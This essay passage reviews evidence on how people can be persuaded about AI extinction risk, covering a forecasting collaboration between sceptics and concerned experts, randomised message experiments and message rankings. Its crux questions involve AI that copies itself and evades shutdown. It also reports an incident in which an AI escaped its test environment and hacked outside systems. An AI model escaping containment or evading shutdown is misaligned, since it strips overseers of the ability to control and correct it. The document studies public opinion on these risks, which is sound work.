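| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Excluding one who was correcting a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The 80 hours of argument therefore did not clearly move them in either direction.

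Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but three of the six cited how politicians and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to talk about regulation. One participant's forecast fell from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the CAIS statement, published the day before the project ended. It was meant to make people take extinction seriously, but it seems to have reassured this participant, who was already concerned. The project had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the discussions.

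Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the remaining gap. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment (giving AI goals compatible with human welfare), but they still put the risk at about one in a thousand. This is evidence against the theory that informed people are sceptical because they haven't learned the concepts.

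But these sceptics were unusually hard to persuade. The institute chose them because they had already spent four months in the tournament and ended it with estimates below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded. Someone who has never thought about the question may be easier to persuade. The concerned group also did less work and had no equivalent course on the sceptical case, so the project was a weaker test of whether worried people can be reassured.

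### Questions that would change their minds

Much of the work went into looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. In a dispute, the most useful cruxes are those whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. If two people disagree about whether a bridge is safe but agree to trust an engineer's inspection, what the inspection will find is a crux.

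For a forecaster's answers to be consistent, they must satisfy:

p(doom) = P(yes) × p(doom if yes) + P(no) × p(doom if no)

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe, her p(doom), at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her p(doom) will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current 20%. The answer to a good crux must be able to change p(doom) a lot. Each answer must also be reasonably likely, because Alice would learn nothing from a question whose answer she already knew.

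The formula also limits how far a consistent sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher, because that chance alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%. If asked to name a likely event that would make him worried, he therefore can't consistently give one.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. People answered most of these in about ten minutes each. The table gives each group's median answers for five events that might happen by 2030. The researchers calculated the forecasts for "no" from the other answers. Because each figure is a separate median, the rows do not fit the formula exactly.

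| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: p(doom) if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: p(doom) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say that their p(doom) has halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
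| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war that lasts at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Most people who have considered it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself. Such a finding would multiply the median sceptic's forecast by ten. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

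Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, but they said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. This suggests that real incidents might persuade such people better than more essays from campaigners. But people may not change their minds in the way they predict. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who thinks AI is safe may imagine an AI resisting shutdown as a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. If a frightening case then occurred, he might change his mind more than he had forecast, or he might find reasons to call that case harmless too.

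Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether the people it trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change his forecast at all if alignment researchers changed their minds, but would change it a great deal if superforecasters did. Sceptics may be deferring to superforecasters, or sensibly inferring that respected colleagues must have learned something. Either way, one superforecaster who changed his mind might persuade the others more effectively than any number of worried AI researchers.

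Several popular subjects were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant on both sides would not change p(doom) if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, if the government required tests before companies released AI systems, or if AI became a much higher priority for one party's voters than for the other's. Peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, at least as the question defined them, would not change it either. Poor wording may explain some of these results. The answers were also noisy. When the concerned group was asked to suppose that AI had killed people in two increasingly deadly incidents, its median forecast was 37% in a ten-minute exercise and 17% on a similar question that allowed about an hour.

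### Timescale, pace and the burden of proof

The two groups agreed about more than their forecasts of extinction suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their long-run forecasts were also close. The sceptics gave a total chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery caused by AI.

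The two groups differed mainly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that even very intelligent machines would need time to acquire physical power, that some work would still require people, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. Sceptics still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, while concerned participants put it at 32%.

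The two groups' dates reflected different ideas of how the world normally changes. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of other large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Neither starting point is absurd, and we could not tell which is the better guide to 2100 by learning more about current AI models.

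The two sides also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needed explaining. Sceptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction, while some of their opponents replied that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. To illustrate with invented numbers, if extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%. Someone who finds all of these numbers plausible still has to decide which calculation applies.

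A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left this reply out when they summarised the concerned side's best arguments. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

Another reader thought the burden of proof fell on the concerned group, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. On this view, people who predict a break with history have to explain how it will happen, and their explanations will naturally have many steps. A third reader accepted this but thought it weakened the concerned group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade clever people with good forecasting records. He also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because if they are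 right they are among the most important people in history. The concerned participants' own answer was that past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology with no precedent.

Many of the sceptics did not consider themselves complacent. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one said. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. A campaigner seeking these two sceptics' support for safety measures might not have needed to spend 80 hours trying to raise their p(doom).

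### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. However, the superforecasters seem to have underestimated progress in AI more than the experts did. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

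These results should make sceptics less confident that dangerous AI is far off, especially if their scepticism depends on slow progress. The results do not show that the experts are right about extinction. Averaging only over events that happened also favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, so a fair comparison has to include predicted advances that did not happen.

Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration run until 2030. Many can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so an early count would favour whichever side expected more to happen. Even answers to all of them may not settle the argument about 2100, because the two groups already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work by then, and their estimates of the danger still differed more than a hundredfold.

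## Randomised experiments with written arguments

A campaigner can usually hope for a few minutes of someone's time, enough for some headlines or a page of argument, rather than 80 hours of discussion about AI risk. Researchers have tested such short texts on more than 12,000 people, mostly Americans with no special knowledge of AI. The texts usually raised concern about extinction a little, but the size of the change depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

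### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for extinction risk from AI on about 570 Americans. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls this a "small and scrappy poll". The two authors started it because they wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. The first results confused them, so they ran four rounds, with 500 people in the largest.

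Each participant estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. An eleventh text served as a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts does not explain how it assigned the texts. It probably did so at random, in which case the comparison between texts is fair, though very imprecise.

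In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate of p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among those who read one of the ten real arguments, the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Neither result is strong evidence that the arguments worked. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 15. The 1.3-point rise is a before-and-after change, and AI Impacts did not subtract the change among people who read the text about music. Two of the real arguments did less to raise p(doom) than the music text did.

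About 45 people read each text. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the sample-size formula given earlier implies that the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between two arguments. Participants answered both before and after reading, which makes smaller differences detectable, but with a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers the threshold would still be about 9 points. The usual effect of a persuasive message would be about 2.5 points, so an argument could have ranked below one that was half as persuasive.

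The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about people and institutions losing control of events. One was that people whose aims seem harmless today might do terrible things with much more power. Another was that AI will help people develop other catastrophic technologies, and a third was that events will move too fast for anyone to make real choices. Arguments about AI as a rival agent or a second intelligent species, which campaigners often use, came next. The arguments the researchers liked least did roughly worst, which is a small reason to think the ranking isn't pure noise.

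The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to the same spot if you've forgotten the number. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Across all formats, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

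People's ratings of the arguments were a poor guide to whether they had changed their minds. Readers rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising p(doom). Perhaps they meant only that AI will contribute to music, which is hard to deny. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero. Field found something similar in a much smaller experiment on AI experts. They rated Stuart Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four readings but did not clearly change their views more after reading it. The same caution applies to rankings of messages by appeal, including the one in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that put extinction last.

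### When the reply comes last

The first round's results confused AI Impacts because most people who changed their estimates lowered them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would occur about one time in 80.

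The likely cause was that AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. It cut them from the second and fourth rounds, where estimates rose overall. The counterarguments were only a few sentences long. To the argument about speed, for example, AI Impacts replied that AI may also speed up the ways people take part in decisions, and that it isn't clear AI will bring very rapid change. If replies this brief can reverse an argument's effect, an essay that a campaigner has tested only on its own may have a quite different effect in public, where people can reply to it.

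However, AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. It compared different rounds, the first of which was very small. The counterarguments also always came second, so their advantage may have been due to their position rather than their content. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. He thought this might reverse the result again, but hoped that the effects of coming last would mostly cancel out and leave the effect of the argument itself. To separate the effects of order and content, a study would need the four-group design described earlier, with the order also randomised and far more than 40 people.

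### The appeal to experts

The argument from expert opinion was the worst of the eleven texts at raising p(doom), behind even the text about music. This is awkward for campaigners, because their best-known public effort is a statement signed by experts.

One explanation is that the argument gave participants a reassuring expert estimate. According to a commenter, it told them that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, whereas participants had started at 24% on average. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate, and if she does, the experts have persuaded her. The commenter also suspected that participants' first answers were higher than their real beliefs, which would make it even easier for them to move towards the experts' figure. The same text might raise the estimate of a sceptic who had started at 1%,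 but AI Impacts could hardly check this with about 45 readers spread over three answer formats.

Another explanation is that people don't think AI experts are good judges of the risk. AI Impacts listed as a counterargument that none of these groups had shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. When one reader of the list asked why anybody would dislike the argument, another replied that AI researchers had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI until recently, and that their forecasts had shifted by 20 years with small changes in the wording of the question.

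The public may also distrust AI scientists more generally. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an analysis of American surveys from 2024 and 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their strongest worry was that AI science would have unintended consequences, and their views did not improve between the two years. This distrust might not make warnings less effective, because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless may ignore their forecasts but become more worried about what they are building.

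More recent experiments seem at first to contradict AI Impacts. In *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), researchers from three American universities report two pre-registered experiments based on the "gateway belief" model. According to this model, reading that scientists agree about something changes a person's estimate of how many scientists agree, which then changes her own beliefs and feelings. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

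These experiments concerned the good that AI might do for society. Greater hope and more support for AI research are close to the opposite of what a message about extinction is meant to produce. The reported effects were also indirect. Even if a message changes how much consensus people perceive, and people who perceive more consensus are more supportive, the message may not have raised support overall. Psychologists have tested consensus messages most in climate research, where the messages change people's estimates of scientific agreement far more than they change worry or support for action.

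Campaigners could not honestly copy the method anyway, because there is no scientific consensus that AI is likely to cause extinction. Many experts do agree that reducing the risk should be a priority, as the CAIS statement says. A message reporting that agreement would be accurate, and it might avoid the problem that AI Impacts seems to have had, because it would not mention 5%. It might also raise support for safety measures without changing p(doom), so an experimenter would need to measure both.

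### Fear and hope

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports far larger effects than AI Impacts does. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, each taking about three minutes: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. He concluded that public perceptions are "highly tractable".

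We can learn little from Wilson's percentages, because he had no control group and asked people how the reading had changed their concern, which invites demand effects. A fifth of his participants were friends and family who had volunteered to help. In the main AI Impacts round, where people gave a number before and after reading, only 20% gave a higher number afterwards. The texts and samples differed, but much of the gap between 79% and 20% probably comes from how the two studies asked. Wilson assigned participants to the four texts at random, so the texts can be compared fairly with each other. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

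Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted her results online under her first name, ran a better-designed experiment for her dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

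The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hope one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fear article's readers rated the existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who answered 1 was a third as large among the fear article's readers as in the control group. This drop is more relevant here than the rise in 7s because the firmest sceptics are the people who answer 1. It suggests that some people who would have dismissed the risk became less dismissive.

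Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles were more supportive than the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under her results nevertheless described a hopeful appeal as one that "creates greater support for AI regulation".

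The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to support one. Women and older people were also more supportive. Both the fear article and the hope article slightly increased people's stated intention to look for more information and to start a conversation about the risks within six months. Johanna did not check whether anyone had those conversations.

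She also tried to explain the results. People found the fear article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect on perceived risk, and the hope article may have raised support for regulation by convincing people that regulation would work. These explanations are weaker than the main comparisons because she randomly assigned the articles but not how people felt about them. People who were frightened by an article may have been readier to believe in the danger beforehand.

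Johanna asked readers to interpret her work with caution. It was her first study of this kind and she had one summer to do it. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, had trouble choosing among statistical methods and ended up with "a bit of a mess". The groups were large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, which is roughly twice the usual effect of a persuasive message. She could therefore easily have missed smaller differences between the articles.

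A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, noticed a more basic problem, which was that each emotion had only one article. The fear article may have worked better because it had a clearer example or a better opening paragraph. A larger sample would not help, since the additional readers would see the same articles, but using several articles of each kind by different writers would. The hope article also described what people were doing to reduce the risk, which the fear article did not, so comparing the two could not separate the effect of hope from the effect of knowing about possible solutions.

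An older experiment on framing has the same limits. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a sentence about AI's social benefits with a "Pandora's box" sentence, which mentioned the end of humanity among other dangers. Support for developing AI was 59% after the first and 55% after the second. Menacing pictures of AI from films made no difference.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

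Critics who prioritise AI's present harms may object to messages about extinction even if those messages persuade people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three pre-registered experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such messages make people worry less about present harms. The first was in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction and similar catastrophes, about present harms or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT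 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. When participants in the third study answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The question asked whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this wording mixed different ideas, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

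The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on views of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Question about present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
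| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, but only the first remained significant after correction. The one negative effect, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, just missed significance (corrected p = 0.051). The paper's title is arguably more confident than this row of the table justifies. The effect had disappeared in June. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published p-value runs from −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop in that study is unlikely. Averaging the May and June results gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which chance could explain.

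The impact question is also a strange measure. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than present harms but rated their impact, if they happened, about the same. Many people probably used the upper part of the scale for anything bad, so the similar ratings may not mean that they considered a threat to humanity's survival only as significant as biased algorithms or job losses.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. However, participants read only five headlines, and years of alarming news might have a different effect. The researchers also took their measurements in 2024, before liberals and conservatives had moved so far apart on the subject. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion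 of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The same objection can be made about institutions, where surveys of individuals cannot test it. A regulator with 50 staff must choose what they work on, even if every citizen worries equally about extinction and discrimination. A foundation must divide a fixed budget, and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against simple distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

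*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more dismissive of the objection and finds its premises largely unsupported. It relies mainly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring present harms as interest in existential risk grew. It adds that concern about extinction may draw attention to other risks, since people who ask how AI could destroy humanity have to consider many ways it could do damage.

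Grunewald's evidence rules out the crudest version of the objection, in which present harms disappear from the agenda. But attention to everything about AI was growing quickly in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so present harms could have received more attention than before and still less than they would have if nobody had been talking about extinction. This version of the objection is much harder to settle than the one about headlines, because nobody can randomly assign governments to hear about extinction or not.

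## Message rankings and focus groups: extinction or nearer harms

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that campaigners can talk about extinction without making people care less about present harms, but this doesn't mean extinction is the best subject to open with. Some campaigners advise starting with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Much of their evidence comes from message rankings and focus groups, which are cheaper than randomised experiments but don't measure persuasion.

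### How a MaxDiff ranking works

When a pollster asks people to rate messages from 1 to 5, many of them give nearly everything a 4. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, makes them choose. Each person sees a few messages, picks the most compelling and the least compelling, and then does the same with another few. The simplest score for a message is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

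Suppose that 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message about | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 15 | 45 | −0.30 |

The scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a best message must also pick a worst one. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all four would get people to call their representatives. Equally, the top message could be the best of four ineffective ones. An average also hides minority preferences. In this example, 15 people liked the extinction message best, and they might be the ones most likely to join a campaign about it.

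### Jobs first, extinction last

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors used this method in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions showing four randomly chosen messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

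Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children were the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages from the other three themes as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest average. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

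Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. Mental health did badly mainly because of one that read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Poor wording could also have lowered the average for existential risk, although the researchers found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

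The winning theme, jobs, also had a weakness. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first without leading readers to contact their representative.

### Why a ranking is not a persuasion effect

The Seismic survey did not ask people for their opinion about extinction both before and after reading, and it had no control group, so its ranking shows which messages people preferred, not whether any of them changed people's minds. The ranking also compares messages with different purposes. A message about unemployment could win every round without making anyone think extinction more likely, and it would then be of little use to a campaigner trying to persuade sceptics of that risk.

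The messages people prefer may also not be the ones that persuade them, as AI Impacts found with its text about music. Climate campaigners have had the same problem. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that involved more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar says that people had asked for gentle, polite messages, but urgent ones telling them what to do worked better in the trial. The trial measured engagement with posts, so it is evidence about how well people predict their own behaviour rather than about their beliefs.

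Even when a popular message persuades people, the size of its lead over other messages may depend on the measure. In 2023 the Potential Energy Coalition, a climate marketing group, tested messages in 23 countries. Gizmodo reported that appeals to future generations were "12 times more effective than other options". Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports that, compared with a control group, such an appeal raised strong support for government action by 11 percentage points. A message about holding polluters accountable raised it by 7 points, so the lead on this measure was far smaller than twelve to one.

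Rankings are useful for drawing up a shortlist, because testing 18 messages in an experiment is expensive. Based on the earlier estimate for detecting a 3-point change in p(doom), 18 messages and a control group would need between 7,400 and 20,700 people, depending on whether participants also give their p(doom) before seeing a message. A campaigner with less money could rank the messages first and test only the top few, but the ranking might already have excluded the most persuasive one.

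### Why did extinction come last?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons. The first, from terror management theory, is that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. The third is that people respond most readily to things that affect their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, adds that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue.

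These reasons are plausible, but the survey didn't test them, as the researchers acknowledge. It recorded which messages people picked, not how they felt about death or how well they understood growth. An experimenter could test the first reason by giving two randomly assigned groups versions of a warning that differ only in whether they mention deaths.

The ranking gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and they came third. Focus groups discussing children kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and the researchers think such stories help make the theme so powerful. If people turned away from any mention of death, these subjects should have done badly too. The result for weapons would count against the theory even if people avoided only thoughts of their own death, because a nuclear or biological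 weapon could kill the reader.

The researchers also have to explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they count among the films that have mobilised the public. They argue that nuclear war did not feel remote to its audience, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to the prospect of mass death when they have something real to compare it with, and messages about AI may be weak because they lack a familiar example.

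Another possibility is that respondents didn't believe the messages. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction has no reason to pick a message saying that it might, even if thinking about death doesn't bother them.

Evidence from outside the survey doesn't settle the matter. Trippenbach and his colleagues point out that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement appeared but stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of chatbot suicides spread in August 2025. They admit that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what the public cares about. The entrepreneur also claims in the essay that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to Seismic's polling, but Trippenbach and his colleagues cite Seismic's 2025 survey as evidence that it had held steady at around 60%.

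### Mobilising people over something else

Trippenbach and his colleagues could fairly reply that they weren't trying to change beliefs about extinction. They want the public to demand rules for AI, and a mother who phones her congressman about the chatbot her son uses helps with that more than a man who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction but does nothing.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, planned a more direct test of what makes people act. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists signing a petition as one of the outcomes. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group ran a pre-registered, randomised trial on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter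 of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last again, in a different country and on a different measure, so Seismic's result is less likely to be due to three badly worded messages. But jobs, which came first in the American ranking, scored little more than half as much as the environment, which Seismic had not included. So even if campaigners should start with nearer harms, these results don't show which one to choose.

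The index also doesn't show how many more people acted. The petition figure covers all participants, whatever they had read. If 30% signed after reading about the environment and 24% after reading about extinction, the difference would matter, but it would be far smaller than the index scores of 100 and 14 suggest. According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry, so this doesn't show that making readers angrier would produce more signatures.

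The essay finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching and the people in Pennsylvania had a particular building to stop.

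The main danger of mobilising people over nearer harms is that they may win laws that address only those harms. A law that pays for retraining, or keeps a data centre out of one county, does not stop a company from building AI that nobody can control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that a campaign could end in shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots, which might calm the public without giving regulators any wider powers.

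Trippenbach and his colleagues think anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting cause. The entrepreneur's essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign over the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram had recommended harmful posts. The Act became a general system for regulating online platforms.

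Neither example involves a risk like extinction, and the essay calls this overlap the "least proven claim" in its argument. Testing whether a chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself is quite different from testing whether a model can resist being shut down, but a regulator would need the same legal power for both, because both require access to the model and the right to delay its release. Campaigners who start with harms to children could therefore ask for that power explicitly, instead of asking for an age limit and hoping that something broader will follow.

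### From present problems to future ones

Instead of choosing between extinction and nearer harms, a campaigner can put them in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this after two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Engagious, a research firm, recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences please them and which lose them. The firm recommends this order:

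1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI escaped its isolated test environment and hacked outside systems.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

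The second step was new in August. The July script had tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Expert opinion had not moved AI Impacts' readers either. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports that they no longer dismissed the future problems as scaremongering.

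This fits the explanation that extinction messages do badly because people have nothing real to compare them with. Seismic ran its ranking nine months before the Hugging Face incident, so a similar test today might have different results.

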